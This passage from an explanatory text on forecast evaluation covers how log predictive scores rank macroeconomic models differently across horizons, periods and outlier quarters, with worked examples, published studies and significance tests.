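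The reversal requires both models to be wrong, since the true process would have the highest expected score at every horizon. B's divergence is also the largest expected gain over B that any forecast based on the history of y could achieve. Two years ahead, that is only 0.10 nats per forecast.

### What a one-quarter lead implies for longer horizons

Only scores for one period ahead add up to a log marginal likelihood, so Bayesian model probabilities depend only on how well each model forecasts one quarter ahead. After 100 quarters, the expected log Bayes factor in the example is 80 nats in favour of A. Bayesian model averaging would then give A almost all the weight at every horizon, including those at which B forecasts better.

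Multi-quarter forecasts also overlap. Two eight-quarter forecasts made one quarter apart share seven of the eight shocks that occur before their outcomes. In the example, even the true model's consecutive eight-quarter errors have a correlation of 0.85, whereas its one-quarter errors are uncorrelated. The overlap makes the variance of its summed log scores about five times what it would be with independent errors, so 100 overlapping forecasts provide about as much information as 20 independent ones. For this reason, *Forecasting in small open emerging economies Evidence from Thailand* (2025) allows for correlation across h − 1 quarters when it tests forecasts at horizon h.

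The slow movement of y adds to the effect of the overlap for A and B. Over 100 forecasts one quarter ahead, A leads by 80 nats on average, with a standard deviation of about 21. Eight quarters ahead, B leads by only 8 nats on average, with a standard deviation of about 19, so A would have the higher sum in roughly a third of samples. Treating the 100 score differences as independent would give a standard deviation of 7.5 and make B's lead look far more reliable than it is.

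### The path and its end point

A two-year forecast can mean the distribution of inflation in the eighth quarter, or the joint distribution of inflation in all eight quarters. The joint log density is the sum of eight one-quarter log densities, each conditional on the quarters before it, by the chain rule. A's KL divergence for the joint distribution is therefore 8 × 0.026, or 0.21 nats. If B treats the quarters as independent, its divergence is 8 × 0.83, or 6.6 nats. B forecasts inflation in the eighth quarter better than A does, but its joint forecast is much worse because its simulated paths jump from quarter to quarter.

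The same identity implies that if a Bayesian model updates its parameters after every quarter, its scores for consecutive, non-overlapping paths add up to exactly its one-quarter log predictive score. The same model therefore ranks first whether such models are compared by these path scores or by their one-quarter scores.

The Cleveland Fed's *Testing for Difference in Path Forecast Accuracy* (2017) builds a test from the link between path evaluation and the joint predictive density. It compares the Federal Reserve staff's Greenbook forecasts with those of four DSGE models. The results show that how forecast errors develop over time can affect the assessment. Comparing mean squared errors separately at each horizon would miss this, because it does not account for whether an error in one quarter tends to continue into the next.

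### Parameters fitted one quarter ahead

Standard likelihood methods choose the model parameters that best predict the next observation. If the model is wrong, other parameter values may forecast better a year ahead.

Suppose that inflation is the sum of a slow component, 90 per cent of which carries over each quarter, and independent noise with the same variance. A forecaster fits a model that predicts each quarter from the previous one alone. Consecutive quarters have a correlation of 0.45, so the model implies that 45 per cent of a deviation remains after one quarter and 0.45⁴, or 4 per cent, after four. The actual correlation between quarters a year apart is 0.33. With unlimited data, a regression of inflation directly on its value four quarters earlier would give a coefficient of 0.33, and its forecasts would score 0.044 nats higher on average than the first model's forecasts for a year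 ahead.

This *direct* method, which *Forecasting in small open emerging economies Evidence from Thailand* also uses for some of its models, needs a separate regression for each horizon. If the one-quarter model is correct, projecting it forward usually wastes less information than the direct method. A low score four quarters ahead can therefore mean either that the model is unsuitable or that the forecaster fitted it for a different task.

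### The euro area before and after 2008

In *Marginalized predictive likelihood comparisons of linear Gaussian state-space models* (2017), Warne, Coenen and Christoffel apply their Kalman-filter method to euro-area forecasts for 1999 to 2011. They compare a DSGE model, a BVAR, a random walk for all the variables, and a DSGE-VAR, which is a VAR whose prior pulls its coefficients towards those implied by the DSGE model.

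The BVAR generally gives the best density forecasts, but its performance worsens substantially when the Great Recession begins. The decline is most noticeable for GDP at longer horizons, where the DSGE and DSGE-VAR models do better. A forecaster who chose a model by its overall record would have picked the BVAR and relied on it for GDP forecasts a year or more ahead just as the other two models became more accurate for those forecasts.

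One might expect any model to lose more at long horizons in a recession, since forecasts made two years earlier contain no warning of it. The inflation example suggests otherwise. Suppose a shock of −5 hits y in a single quarter. One quarter ahead, the shock lowers one of the true model's log scores by 5²/2, or 12.5 nats. Eight quarters ahead, it affects eight outcomes whose forecasts were made before it, with errors of −5, −4.5, −4.05 and so on. The total loss is

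(5² + 4.5² + 4.05² + … ) / (2 × 4.29) = 12.5

The totals are equal because the true forecast variance, 4.29, is built from the same shrinking factors as the errors. The shock also interacts with other shocks, but these effects average to zero. A model whose forecast variance eight quarters ahead is only half the true variance would lose 25 nats.

A model with the right persistence and variances therefore has no special difficulty at long horizons. The BVAR's larger decline there suggests that it forecast too quick a recovery in GDP growth or gave too little probability to a long slump. Either error would lower its log scores, so the scores cannot be used to tell them apart.

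### Different weights for different horizons in Australia

Gerard and Nimark's *Combining Multivariate Density Forecasts Using Predictive Criteria* (2008) calculates a separate set of weights for each horizon. It forecasts Australian GDP growth, underlying inflation and the central bank's policy rate. The 13 candidate models are three BVARs, three VARs without a prior, a DSGE model and six factor models. Each factor model condenses a large panel of economic series into one to three summary series and adds these to a VAR.

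The models first use data from 1992 to 2000 and forecast up to eight quarters ahead. The researchers then add one quarter of data at a time until the third quarter of 2007. At horizon h, a model's weight is its product of predictive likelihoods divided by the sum of these products over all 13 models, as if each product were a marginal likelihood. The following table sums the published weights by type of model. Some columns total slightly less than one because of rounding.

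| Type of model | 1 quarter | 2 quarters | 4 quarters | 8 quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BVAR (three versions) | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| VAR without a prior (three) | 0.32 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Factor model (six) | 0.03 | 0.43 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| DSGE | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

At eight quarters, a version with one factor and two lags has most of the factor models' weight, 0.84. At one quarter, this model has a weight of 0.03 and the BVAR with two lags has 0.25. That difference corresponds to a lead of about 2 nats for the BVAR over 27 forecasts, which is weak evidence. At eight quarters the factor model leads the same BVAR by at least 5 nats, but over only about 20 forecasts. The outcomes of those forecasts span five years, or two and a half separate two-year periods, all before the global financial crisis. Because the forecasts overlap, the weights at eight quarters probably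 overstate the strength of the evidence.

This BVAR's root mean squared error is no larger than the factor model's for any of the three variables at any horizon, so the size of the errors does not explain the change in weights. For the policy rate eight quarters ahead, it is 0.51 percentage points, against 0.60 for the factor model. The factor model's higher score must come from the shape and width of its predictive distribution. Its PIT values also suggest that it best describes the three variables jointly.

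Gerard and Nimark also set all the forecast correlations between the variables to zero to check whether the factor model gained from them, and the weights were almost unchanged. The weights are concentrated because the same models forecast each variable well, and these advantages add up in the joint score. For GDP growth alone, no model had a weight above 0.20 at eight quarters.

The DSGE model has the smallest GDP errors eight quarters ahead, yet its weight is zero at every horizon. Its distributions were too wide. Gerard and Nimark suggest this may be because the data do not fit the restrictions that economic theory places on the model. The model would then need larger shocks to account for the past, and it would project shocks of that size into the future. The log score penalises excess width heavily when there are several variables. For three independent variables, doubling all the standard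 deviations lowers the score by 0.95 nats per forecast, or 26 nats over 27 forecasts, which would reduce a model's weight to less than one in a hundred billion.

There was little formal evidence that combining the models with estimated weights gave better forecasts than the best single model or an equally weighted combination of one model of each main type. The test was weak, however, because only 12 combined forecasts eight quarters ahead were available.

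### Data that arrive late

Both the Australian study and Berg's used the figures available at the end of the research. Statistical offices publish GDP after a delay and then revise it. McAdam and Warne (2020), in *Density forecast combinations*, use the data available at each date to compare five ways of combining density forecasts, including fixed weights, pools and Bayesian model averaging, up to eight quarters ahead. They point out that the figures later used as actual outcomes typically differ from those a forecaster could have used to calculate weights. They introduce the terms observation lag and information lag to keep track of the delays.

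The delays matter most at long horizons. Suppose a forecaster treats the figure published one year after a quarter as the actual outcome. The latest outcome available for scoring is then four quarters old, and the eight-quarter forecast of it was made eight quarters before that. In the autumn of 2008, weights for two-year forecasts would have depended on forecasts made no later than the autumn of 2005, whereas the latest usable one-quarter forecast would have been five quarters old. Weights based on recent performance therefore adapt slowly at the horizons where the euro-area BVAR deteriorated most.

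Revisions affect scores more at short horizons. If they add independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to the outcomes in the inflation example, the true model's expected score falls by 0.125 nats one quarter ahead but by only 0.03 eight quarters ahead, where the forecast is already wide. Choosing between first and revised figures could therefore change a close ranking at one quarter but have almost no effect at eight.

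### Comparisons by horizon from 2025 and 2026

A skill score is the percentage by which a model improves on a benchmark's average score. Pohle, Zahn and Lerch (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Forecast Comparisons*, calculate skill scores for joint forecasts of US GDP growth, inflation and the federal funds rate. The model is a BVAR with coefficients that change over time, and the benchmark is the same model with constant coefficients. They use the energy score, a version of the CRPS for several variables. (Percentages would not make sense for the log score, whose sign depends on the unit of measurement.)

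The changing coefficients improve the forecasts by 15 per cent one quarter ahead, and the gain gradually declines at longer horizons. It is positive at every horizon, but a 90 per cent band that covers all the horizons together excludes zero only up to three quarters ahead. A naive band, which treats the scores as independent and each horizon as the only one tested, is much too narrow. Allowing for dependence over time roughly doubles its width, and allowing for the number of horizons widens it considerably more.

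Differences between models can also grow with the horizon, as A's divergence does in the inflation example. *Origins and Nature of Macroeconomic Instability in Vector Autoregressions* (2025) uses the CRPS to compare VARs with changing coefficients at one, two, four and eight quarters. All the models forecast inflation about equally well up to two quarters ahead. At four and eight quarters, the standard version tends to produce very diffuse distributions and score worse, while a version in which common factors drive the coefficient changes scores noticeably better.

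Some papers still focus on one-quarter results. *Dynamic Factor Stochastic Volatility-in-Mean VAR for Large Macroeconomic Panels* (2026) produces forecasts up to four quarters ahead, but its main text concentrates on one quarter to study immediate predictive ability, and the four-quarter results are in a supplement. The supplement is a better starting point for someone who needs forecasts for the coming year.

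In *Macroeconomic forecasting during recessions and expansions*, Čapek, Chalmovianský and Reichel (2026) evaluate 11 DSGE models and two BVARs for the US and the euro area. No model is best throughout. Simple models do well at short horizons and in stable periods, while richer DSGE models, such as those with financial frictions, improve forecasts during recessions. These findings are consistent with the euro-area results for 1999 to 2011, but they also make it hard to separate the effects of horizon and period.

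Weather forecasts show a reversal more cleanly because there are many more of them. Pohle and colleagues compare temperature forecasts for Europe in 2022 at 31 horizons. Forecasts from the AI model Pangu-Weather, with uncertainty added by a statistical method, are significantly better than the European weather centre's physics-based forecasts up to about 100 hours ahead. Beyond 150 hours, the physics-based forecasts are more accurate.

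### Choosing what to score

If a decision depends on inflation two years from now, the most direct approach is to score forecasts of inflation two years ahead. *Forecasting with Bayesian Panel Vector Autoregressions Using the R Package bpvars* (2026) describes software that calculates the log predictive score at a chosen horizon, for one variable or for all variables jointly. The disadvantage is that there is little independent evidence at this horizon, whichever software is used.

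Adding up the scores for all horizons does not solve this problem. In the inflation example, the divergences for one to eight quarters add up to 0.86 nats for A and 2.64 for B. A has the better total because the differences are largest at short horizons, and the total does not show that B is better at seven and eight quarters.

Many decisions depend on several quarters. A central bank might care about average inflation over the next two years, for which A's divergence is 0.16 nats and B's is 2.06. B does badly because it treats quarterly errors as independent, so they largely cancel in the average. It gives the average a variance of 0.66, when the average's long-run variance is 4.07. The forecaster can calculate each model's density for the two-year average and score that single number. This takes account of the path without requiring a density for every quarter.

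Scoring the complete path makes sense if the order of events matters, as in estimating the probability of two consecutive quarters of falling GDP. But a path of eight quarters for three variables has 24 dimensions, and a normal approximation to its density needs 300 variances and covariances. The score also depends on accuracy about every quarterly movement, most of which may be irrelevant to the decision.

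A forecaster who weights models separately at each horizon can use a BVAR for the next quarter and a factor model for the next year. In *Macroeconomic forecasting in the euro area using predictive combinations of DSGE models*, Čapek, Crespo Cuaresma and colleagues (2022) test horizon-specific weights on six DSGE models, one and four quarters ahead. The combinations were competitive with the individual models, but they improved on them only in particular periods and for particular variables and horizons. No weighting method was best in every case.

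Horizon-specific weights also give separate distributions for next quarter and next year, but no joint distribution of the two. The forecaster therefore cannot calculate the probability that growth will be weak at both horizons without a further assumption about how the two outcomes are related.

*Decision Synthesis in Monetary Policy* (2024) proposes weighting models by several objectives at once, such as keeping inflation near its target in each of the next eight quarters. Policymakers then don't have to choose a single horizon, but they must decide how much each objective counts. When only about 20 long-horizon forecasts are available, as in Australia, it would be prudent to keep the weights closer to equal than the scores alone would make them, because giving moderate weight to a slightly worse model does little harm compared with relying entirely on the wrong one.

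## How a few quarters decide the sum for US macroeconomic forecasts

Geweke and Amisano's *Prediction with Misspecified Models* also compares three models of the US economy. The models jointly forecast seven series one quarter ahead: hours worked, inflation, the federal funds rate (the central bank's policy rate), and growth in consumption, investment, output and real wages. The series and the horizon stay the same throughout, so the comparison shows how much a ranking can depend on the period alone.

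The DSGE model is the one Smets and Wouters published in 2007. The VAR is Bayesian and uses the previous four quarters of each series. The dynamic factor model uses three common factors to explain the movements of the seven series and five others, including share prices and unemployment. The 179 forecasts run from the first quarter of 1966 to the third quarter of 2010, and each uses data from 1951 up to the quarter before.

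| Mean log score | Quarters | Factor model | DSGE | VAR | Equal-weight pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1966–84 | 76 | −7.1169 | −7.3596 | −8.0163 | −6.8530 |
| 1985–2007 | 92 | −4.8089 | −4.7604 | −4.4767 | −4.4933 |
| 2008–10 | 11 | −9.0647 | −8.9153 | −8.9459 | −8.6604 |
| Whole sample | 179 | −6.1065 | −6.1866 | −6.2945 | −5.8028 |

All the scores are higher during the Great Moderation (1985 to 2007) because the economy was calmer and easier to forecast.

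Over the whole sample, the factor model leads the DSGE model by 0.0801 nats per quarter, or 14.3 nats in total. If the two models start with equal probabilities, that gives odds of about 1.7 million to one in its favor. But the factor model scores highest of the three only up to 1984, and lowest in both later periods. The VAR, which comes last overall, is the best single model for the 23 years from 1985. The DSGE model's first place after 2007 means little, since it leads the VAR by only 0.3 nats over 11 quarters.

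Bayesian model averaging gives the factor model almost all the weight from the early 1970s on, so it relies on the model with the lowest score throughout the Great Moderation. The equal-weight pool benefits from the models' different errors and beats the factor model by 54 nats over the whole sample. It scores below the best single model only from 1985 to 2007, by 1.5 nats in total.

### Where the factor model gained its lead

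A longer companion study, Amisano and Geweke (2012), in *Prediction Using Several Macroeconomic Models*, uses revised data and continues to the end of 2011. Its totals show when the factor model gained and lost ground. (The shorter paper's figures do not quite add up. Weighted by the number of quarters, its period means imply a lead of 12.3 nats over the DSGE model instead of 14.3.)

| Factor model's lead, in nats | Over the DSGE model | Over the VAR |
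|---|---|---|
| 1966–84 | 19.1 | 68.4 |
| 1985–2007 | −1.4 | −27.1 |
| 2008–11 | −4.5 | −2.7 |
| Whole period | 13.2 | 38.6 |

The posterior probabilities therefore depend on when the comparison starts. If the models have equal probabilities at the start of 1966, the factor model is practically certain by the end of 1984. If they have equal probabilities at the start of 1985, the VAR is practically certain by the end of 2007. A comparison that starts in 2008 gives the DSGE model a probability of 84 per cent by the end of 2011, the VAR 15 per cent and the factor model 1 per cent.

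Within each period, the gains and losses are also concentrated in a few quarters. The three models' quarterly scores have correlations above 0.9, largely because all three gave low probabilities to some extreme outcomes. Their scores also tend to differ most in the quarters with these outcomes, because the models assign very different probabilities to rare events. In many of the twelve quarters with the lowest average scores, one model did much better than the other two. That model was usually the factor model, but in the last quarter of 2008 it was the DSGE model.

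Amisano and Geweke rank all 184 quarters from lowest average score to highest, then add up each model's shortfall from the equal-weight pool in that order. Over the worst 50 quarters, the factor model scores almost as well as the pool, but the VAR falls more than 85.7 nats behind. The VAR outscores the pool over the other 134 quarters combined, which reduces its final shortfall to 85.7 nats.

Interest rates are part of the explanation. The standard deviation of the federal funds rate was almost four times as large in 1966–84 as in 1951–65, the period to which the models were first fitted. Many of the rate changes of the 1970s and early 1980s therefore fell outside the models' 99 per cent forecast ranges. The ranges widened as new data were added, but the VAR's ranges remained somewhat narrower than those of the other two models from 1970 to 1983.

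Averaging over a model's parameters instead of plugging in estimates widens the forecasts, and this also helps mainly in such quarters. Averaging raised the VAR's score by 144 nats in 1966–84 but lowered it by 8 nats in 1985–2007.

### A surprise of five standard deviations

If a forecast is normal with standard deviation s, and the outcome is z of these standard deviations from its mean, the log score is

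−½ ln(2π) − ln s − z²/2

The last term grows with the square of the standardised error z. Compared with an outcome at the forecast mean, an error of one standard deviation lowers the log predictive likelihood by 0.5 nats. An error of five standard deviations lowers it by 12.5 nats, nearly as much as the factor model's lead over the DSGE model after 45 years.

The table compares normal forecasts with standard deviations of 1 and 1.25 and a Student t forecast with 5 degrees of freedom, scaled to have a variance of 1.

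| Distance of the outcome from the forecast mean | Narrow normal | Wide normal | Student t |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.92 | −1.14 | −0.71 |
| 1 | −1.42 | −1.46 | −1.58 |
| 2 | −2.92 | −2.42 | −3.26 |
| 3 | −5.42 | −4.02 | −4.87 |
| 5 | −13.42 | −9.14 | −7.41 |

If the outcomes really come from N(0,1), the narrow forecast scores an average of 0.043 nats per quarter higher than the wide one. With a single outcome at 5, the wide forecast scores 4.28 nats higher for that quarter, which cancels the narrow forecast's average gain over 99 ordinary quarters. The Student t scores 6.0 nats higher than the narrow normal in the same quarter. It gives an outcome at least this far from the mean a probability of about 1 in 750, compared with about 1 in 1.7 million under the narrow normal.

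When a forecast covers several series, moderate surprises in the same quarter can together lower the sum as much as one large surprise. If the forecast errors are independent, three errors of three standard deviations lower it by 13.5 nats, slightly more than one error of five standard deviations. Recessions often produce such quarters because output, investment and employment all fall together.

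### The first months of the pandemic

The spring of 2020 brought surprises far larger than five standard deviations. US payroll employment fell by about 15 per cent between March and April, nearly 16 times the largest previous monthly fall. *Addressing COVID-19 Outliers in BVARs with Stochastic Volatility* (Carriero, Clark and colleagues, 2022) compares Bayesian VARs of 16 monthly US series that differ in how they treat such outliers.

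- The constant-variance model assumes that shocks always have the same variance.
- The stochastic volatility model lets the variances drift, and treats every change in them as lasting.
- The outlier model also allows the volatility of any series to jump for a single month, by a factor of between 2 and 20. A variant adds smaller and more frequent jumps.
- The missing-data model has stochastic volatility but ignores any observation more than five interquartile ranges from its series' median.

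From March 2020 to February 2021, the outlier model had the highest sum of one-month-ahead log scores, followed by its variant. The missing-data model scored about 950 log points below the stochastic volatility model, and the constant-variance model did worst. Nearly all of the two outlier models' advantage over the stochastic volatility model that year came from March to June 2020.

The missing-data model did badly because it excluded the extreme observations from its volatility estimates, and so gave little probability to further extremes. Its estimate of the volatility of payroll growth peaked at about 8 in April 2020, compared with nearly 60 in the stochastic volatility model. Afterwards, the stochastic volatility model overstated volatility. Its estimate was still around 20 in September and was projected to stay there, so its forecast ranges remained very wide.

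Carriero and colleagues considered the pandemic sample too short to test average forecast accuracy, so they reported the summed scores with and without the four months. In their comparisons over earlier periods, the plain stochastic volatility model scored best from 1985 to 2007, as the VAR did in the three-model study, while the outlier model scored best in the more volatile periods of 1975–84 and 2008–14. They still recommend the variant with smaller jumps, because its density forecasts were modestly better at longer horizons by the CRPS, which is less sensitive to tail outcomes than the log score.

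Leaving out extreme months after seeing the outcomes favours models with narrow forecasts. In the example above, it would remove the only quarter in which the narrow normal lost heavily. The shorter sum still shows how well models forecast in ordinary times, but someone who needs a model that forecasts well during the next shock should give more weight to the full sum.

### A quarter whose score is hard to compute

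An extreme outcome can also make the computed score unreliable. In *Log predictive density score estimation in the presence of outliers*, Gustafsson and Villani (2026) fit a Bayesian VAR to US GDP growth, inflation and the federal funds rate, and score 200 quarterly forecasts from 1970 to 2019. In the third quarter of 1980, the federal funds rate was far lower than the model had predicted.

The usual method averages the density of the outcome over simulated parameter draws. A few draws can dominate this average when the outcome is far in the tail, as they can when there are many variables. Even with 20,000 draws, the estimated score for this one quarter differed by up to four or five nats between runs of the same model on the same data. The estimates also tend to be too low, as in the fifteen-variable example.

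This noise can change which model a researcher selects. Gustafsson and Villani used the total score to choose how strongly the prior should shrink the coefficients, with lower settings shrinking them more. With 5,000 draws, five runs of the usual method gave settings between 0.30 and 0.80. When they instead calculated the total as the log marginal likelihood of the full sample minus that of the training sample, they got 0.50 or 0.55 every time. The two calculations are equivalent in theory, but the second is more stable because it relies mainly on parameter values that fit the data well. However, it requires an accurate estimate of the marginal likelihood, which is hard to obtain for some very large models.

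A model whose shocks follow a Student t distribution with 5 degrees of freedom largely avoids the problem, because it gives the 1980 outcome a reasonable probability. The usual method's total for this model had a standard deviation of only 0.54 nats between runs.

### Plots of the running difference

A plot of the running score difference shows when one model gained on another. Let d_t be model A's log score at date t minus model B's. The plot shows the sum so far:

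D_t = d₁ + d₂ + … + d_t

A steady upward slope means A forecasts better in most quarters, and a sudden jump means one quarter accounts for the gain. The last point is the difference between the two models' total scores. The change in height between any two dates is the difference in their scores over that period, so a reader can ignore the early quarters without recalculating anything.

The factor model's cumulative lead over the VAR reaches 68 nats at the end of 1984, falls to 41 by the end of 2007 and ends at 39. The final value alone doesn't show that the VAR had been gaining for most of the previous 27 years.

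*Nowcasting in a Pandemic using Non-Parametric Mixed Frequency VARs* (2020) uses such plots for estimates of current-quarter GDP growth made before the official figures appear.

The paper compares a VAR built from regression trees, which can capture nonlinear relationships, with a linear one. The tree-based model's lead tends to grow gradually until 2019 and then jump in 2020. The gradual rise is evidence that it was also better in ordinary quarters. *Fast and Order-invariant Inference in Bayesian VARs with Non-Parametric Shocks* (2023) plots leads over time in the same way, for joint forecasts of US inflation, GDP growth and unemployment from 1977 to 2022. The gains from its more flexible distribution of shocks come largely from the financial crisis and the pandemic.

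A slope can also arise by chance, since the line for two equally good models may drift in one direction for years. Choosing the start and end of a period after looking at the plot makes such a drift seem more significant than it is.

### Three tests of a score difference

Diebold and Mariano proposed the standard test in 1995. It divides the mean difference d̄ by its standard error:

DM = d̄ / se(d̄), where se(d̄)² = (1/T) [ γ₀ + 2(w₁γ₁ + w₂γ₂ + …) ]

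Here γ₀ is the variance of d_t, and γ_k is the covariance between differences k quarters apart. The weights w_k shrink towards zero as k grows, because a short sample gives poor estimates of the covariances at long lags. If good quarters for one model tend to follow each other, the covariances are positive and the standard error is larger. In a long sample, the statistic is approximately standard normal when the true mean difference is zero, so a value beyond ±1.96 is significant at the 5 per cent level.

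Diebold (2012), in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy, Twenty Years Later*, stresses that the test rests on the single assumption that the difference has a constant mean and variance, and covariances that depend only on the lag. This is doubtful for the factor model and the VAR in the US results, because their mean difference falls from +0.90 nats in 1966–84 to −0.33 in 1985–2007. Diebold considers the assumption a useful approximation in many cases, and recommends plotting the differences and testing them for breaks.

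A lead from a few quarters can produce a very large Bayes factor but an insignificant test statistic. Suppose models A and B have identical scores except in k quarters, and A leads by the same amount in each of those. If k is small compared with the sample and the quarters are far apart, the statistic is about √k, regardless of the size of the lead. A lead from a single quarter therefore gives a statistic of about 1, which is not significant, even if the lead is 100 nats and the Bayes factor is e^100. Significance requires at least four such quarters.

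The factor model's 14.3-nat lead over the DSGE model is significant only if the quarterly differences have a standard deviation below 0.55 nats, assuming no autocorrelation. A single quarter with a gap of 7.3 nats would push the standard deviation above that limit. The lead could therefore be insignificant under this test even though it corresponds to odds of 1.7 million to one.

Amisano and Giacomini (2007) introduced a weighted version of the test, which multiplies each difference in log predictive likelihood by a weight that depends on the outcome. A researcher can use the weights to emphasise the centre of the distribution, both tails or only one. *Evaluating predictive densities of US output growth and inflation* (Rossi and Sekhposyan, 2014) lists the weighted test among those of which model's density is closest to the unknown true density. However, the weights can reward false forecasts.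 If only outcomes below −1 count and the truth is N(0,1), a forecaster who moves all the probability below −1, in proportion to the true density there, scores 1.84 nats more than the true density on every outcome that counts.

Giacomini and White's conditional version (2006) tests whether a forecaster could have used information available at the time to predict which model would score better. The researcher multiplies each difference in score by variables known when the forecast was made, such as the previous difference or a recession indicator, and tests whether the average of each product is zero. The test can reject equal performance even when two models have the same average score, for example if one is better in recessions and the other in expansions, in which case a forecaster could gain by switching between them.

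| Test | What it averages | Null hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Diebold–Mariano | The score difference | The expected difference is zero |
| Amisano–Giacomini | The difference times a weight based on the outcome | The expected weighted difference is zero |
| Giacomini–White | The difference times variables known at the forecast date | The expected difference is zero whatever was known at that date |

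None of these null hypotheses requires either model to be true. Two very poor forecasts can satisfy all three.

### Comparing forecasts and comparing models

Diebold argues that much of the later literature misuses the 1995 test. The test was designed to compare forecasts from any source, such as surveys, financial markets or a firm's secret model, and it needs only the record of their errors. Many researchers instead use it to choose between two models that they fit themselves, by holding back part of a historical sample and forecasting it.

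Because the forecasts depend on estimated parameters, the correct distribution of the statistic can then depend on whether one model is a special case of the other, how the researcher estimates the parameters, and whether the estimation window grows or rolls. For example, if a small model is true and a larger one contains it, the two forecasts become identical as the estimates converge, and the variance of their difference shrinks towards zero. The conditional test avoids this by comparing the forecasts with their estimation error included, but it requires an estimation window of limited length. The growing samples in the US study do not meet that condition.

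Diebold also objects that holding data back wastes information. To choose a model, Diebold prefers methods that use the whole sample, such as marginal likelihoods or information criteria, which reward fit but penalise extra parameters. For Bayesian models the two approaches differ less than this suggests, because the log marginal likelihood is itself a sum of one-period log scores, including the early ones that depend most on the prior.

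Diebold still considers historical forecasting exercises useful for finding out when and why one model did better, provided they use the data available at the time. The breakdown by period for the three US models serves that purpose, although it uses revised data.

### When the standard error is too small

Sivula, Magnusson and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty in Bayesian Leave-One-Out Cross-Validation Based Model Comparison*, study the standard error of a score difference when the models predict each observation from all the others. They find that the usual estimate is often too small, and that it can be unreliable when the models make similar predictions, when the data contain outliers that the models do not allow for, or when there are few observations.

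In cross-validation, each observation helps to fit the models that predict all the others, so the score differences are not independent, and no estimator of their variance is unbiased in general. When the models are similar, the error in the estimated difference can also have a very skewed distribution, which a normal approximation does not capture. In some cases the skewness remains even as the sample grows without limit. In simulations with 128 observations, outliers also biased the estimated difference, and a larger standard error would not correct that bias. Sivula and colleagues therefore recommend checking and improving the models before comparing them, and warn that small samples cannot reliably reveal small differences.

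Forecasts made in sequence do not use later observations to predict earlier ones, but outliers and short samples can mislead in the same way. Suppose outcomes usually come from N(0,1), but 1 per cent of quarters, at random, bring a five-standard-deviation surprise. The narrow and wide normal forecasts from the earlier table have almost exactly the same expected score, because one surprise offsets 99 ordinary quarters. The quarterly difference between their scores has a true standard deviation of 0.50 nats.

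About 37 per cent of samples of 100 quarters contain no surprise. In those samples, the narrow forecast leads by 4.3 nats on average, and the estimated standard deviation is typically about 0.25, half the true value. The standard error is therefore too small in the samples where the narrow forecast looks best. Allowing for autocorrelation does not help, because the missing variation comes from surprises, which these samples do not contain.

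## Simulated regressions where a higher score goes with worse estimates

Even when a large test sample removes most of the luck from a comparison, the model with the higher log predictive score can make larger forecast errors or give a misleading answer about a parameter. Log scores and squared errors also conflicted in Berg's euro-area forecasts, but there were fewer than 50 forecasts and the true process was unknown. Deshpande and colleagues simulate their data, so they know the true process, and use test sets of at least 10,000 observations.

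### The right noise with the wrong line

In their simplest example, Deshpande and colleagues draw x uniformly between 0 and 25 and set y equal to x plus noise from a Laplace distribution with variance 1. A Laplace distribution has a sharper peak and fatter tails than a normal one. They fit two models to 100,000 observations by maximum likelihood, estimating the slope and the width of the noise in each. One model assumes normal noise and a line through the origin, so it can fit the correct mean. The other correctly assumes Laplace noise, but its intercept is fixed at 0.45 instead of 0.

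The table gives their results on 395,000 test observations, with the exact values for the truth added. The root mean squared error (RMSE) measures the typical size of errors in the point forecasts.

| Forecast | Mean log score | Cost relative to the truth | RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| The truth | −1.347 | 0 | 1.000 |
| Normal noise, correct line | −1.420 | 0.073 | 1.000 |
| Laplace noise, shifted line | −1.389 | 0.042 | 1.025 |

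The Laplace model has the higher score and the larger errors. Chance can't explain either gap, because the standard error of each mean log score is only 0.002 and the 95 per cent intervals for the two RMSEs do not overlap.

The Laplace density of an error e is exp(−|e|/b)/(2b), and its log is −ln(2b) − |e|/b. The average of |e| is b, so the expected score of the true distribution is −ln(2b) − 1. A variance of 1 requires b = 1/√2, which gives an expected score of −1.347.

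Assuming the wrong noise shape lowers the score by ½ ln π − ½, or 0.072 nats per forecast, however wide the noise is. The reduction from using the wrong line depends on how far off the line is. Maximum likelihood partly compensates for the forced starting point with a slope of about 0.973, so the line is 0.45 too high at x = 0, correct near x = 17, and 0.22 too low at x = 25. These offsets raise the mean absolute error from 0.707 to 0.738, which lowers the score by the log of the ratio of the two errors, or 0.043 nats per forecast. If the line had to start above about 0.6, the wrong line would lower the score more than the wrong noise shape does, and the normal model would have the higher score.

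The normal model is more useful for estimating the average value of y at a given x, but the Laplace model is more useful for estimating the chance that y lies more than 3 above the true line. That chance is actually 0.7 per cent. The normal model gives 0.1 per cent and the Laplace model about 1.0 per cent on average.

### An accurate curve with too much stated noise

A second example uses Gaussian processes, which are prior distributions over curves. The true curve is sin(2x), with normal noise of variance 0.1. Deshpande and colleagues fit one model that assumes a repeating curve, and fix its noise variance at 1.6, sixteen times the true value. They fit another that assumes only a smooth curve, and estimate its noise variance from the data. With 100 training observations, the repeating model recovers the curve well. Its RMSE is 0.355, close to the 0.316 that the true curve itself would get.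 The smooth model misses the waves and forecasts values near zero. Its RMSE is 0.737, yet its log score is substantially higher than the repeating model's.

The formula for a normal forecast shows how this can happen. With a variance of at least 1.6, the repeating model can score at most about −1.19, however accurate its curve is. If each model's stated variance matched its squared errors, the smooth model would score about −1.11 and the repeating model about −0.38.

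A simple correction to the stated noise would reverse the comparison, so it is weak evidence about which curve is better. A researcher could detect the problem by comparing the repeating model's mean squared error, 0.126, with its stated variance. The Laplace example is stronger evidence of a real conflict between the two measures, because both of its models already used their best noise widths.

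### A wide interval for a slope

Many researchers fit a regression to learn about its coefficients rather than to forecast. In Bayesian work, they want the posterior distribution of the coefficients, which is often too hard to calculate exactly, so they approximate it. Many papers in machine learning compare these approximations by their log scores on test data.

Deshpande and colleagues show that choosing the highest log score can select a very poor approximation to the posterior. They simulate 100 observations in which y has a mean of x and a noise variance that rises with x. The model has the correct line but assumes that the noise variance is always 1. Its exact posterior gives a 95 per cent interval for the slope of [0.63, 1.07], which excludes zero. They then take a normal approximation that is almost identical to the exact posterior, and multiply its variance by 5, 10, 15 and 30. The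 log score rises with each increase, but the widest version's interval for the slope is [−0.29, 1.99], so a researcher who used it would fail to conclude that x and y are related.

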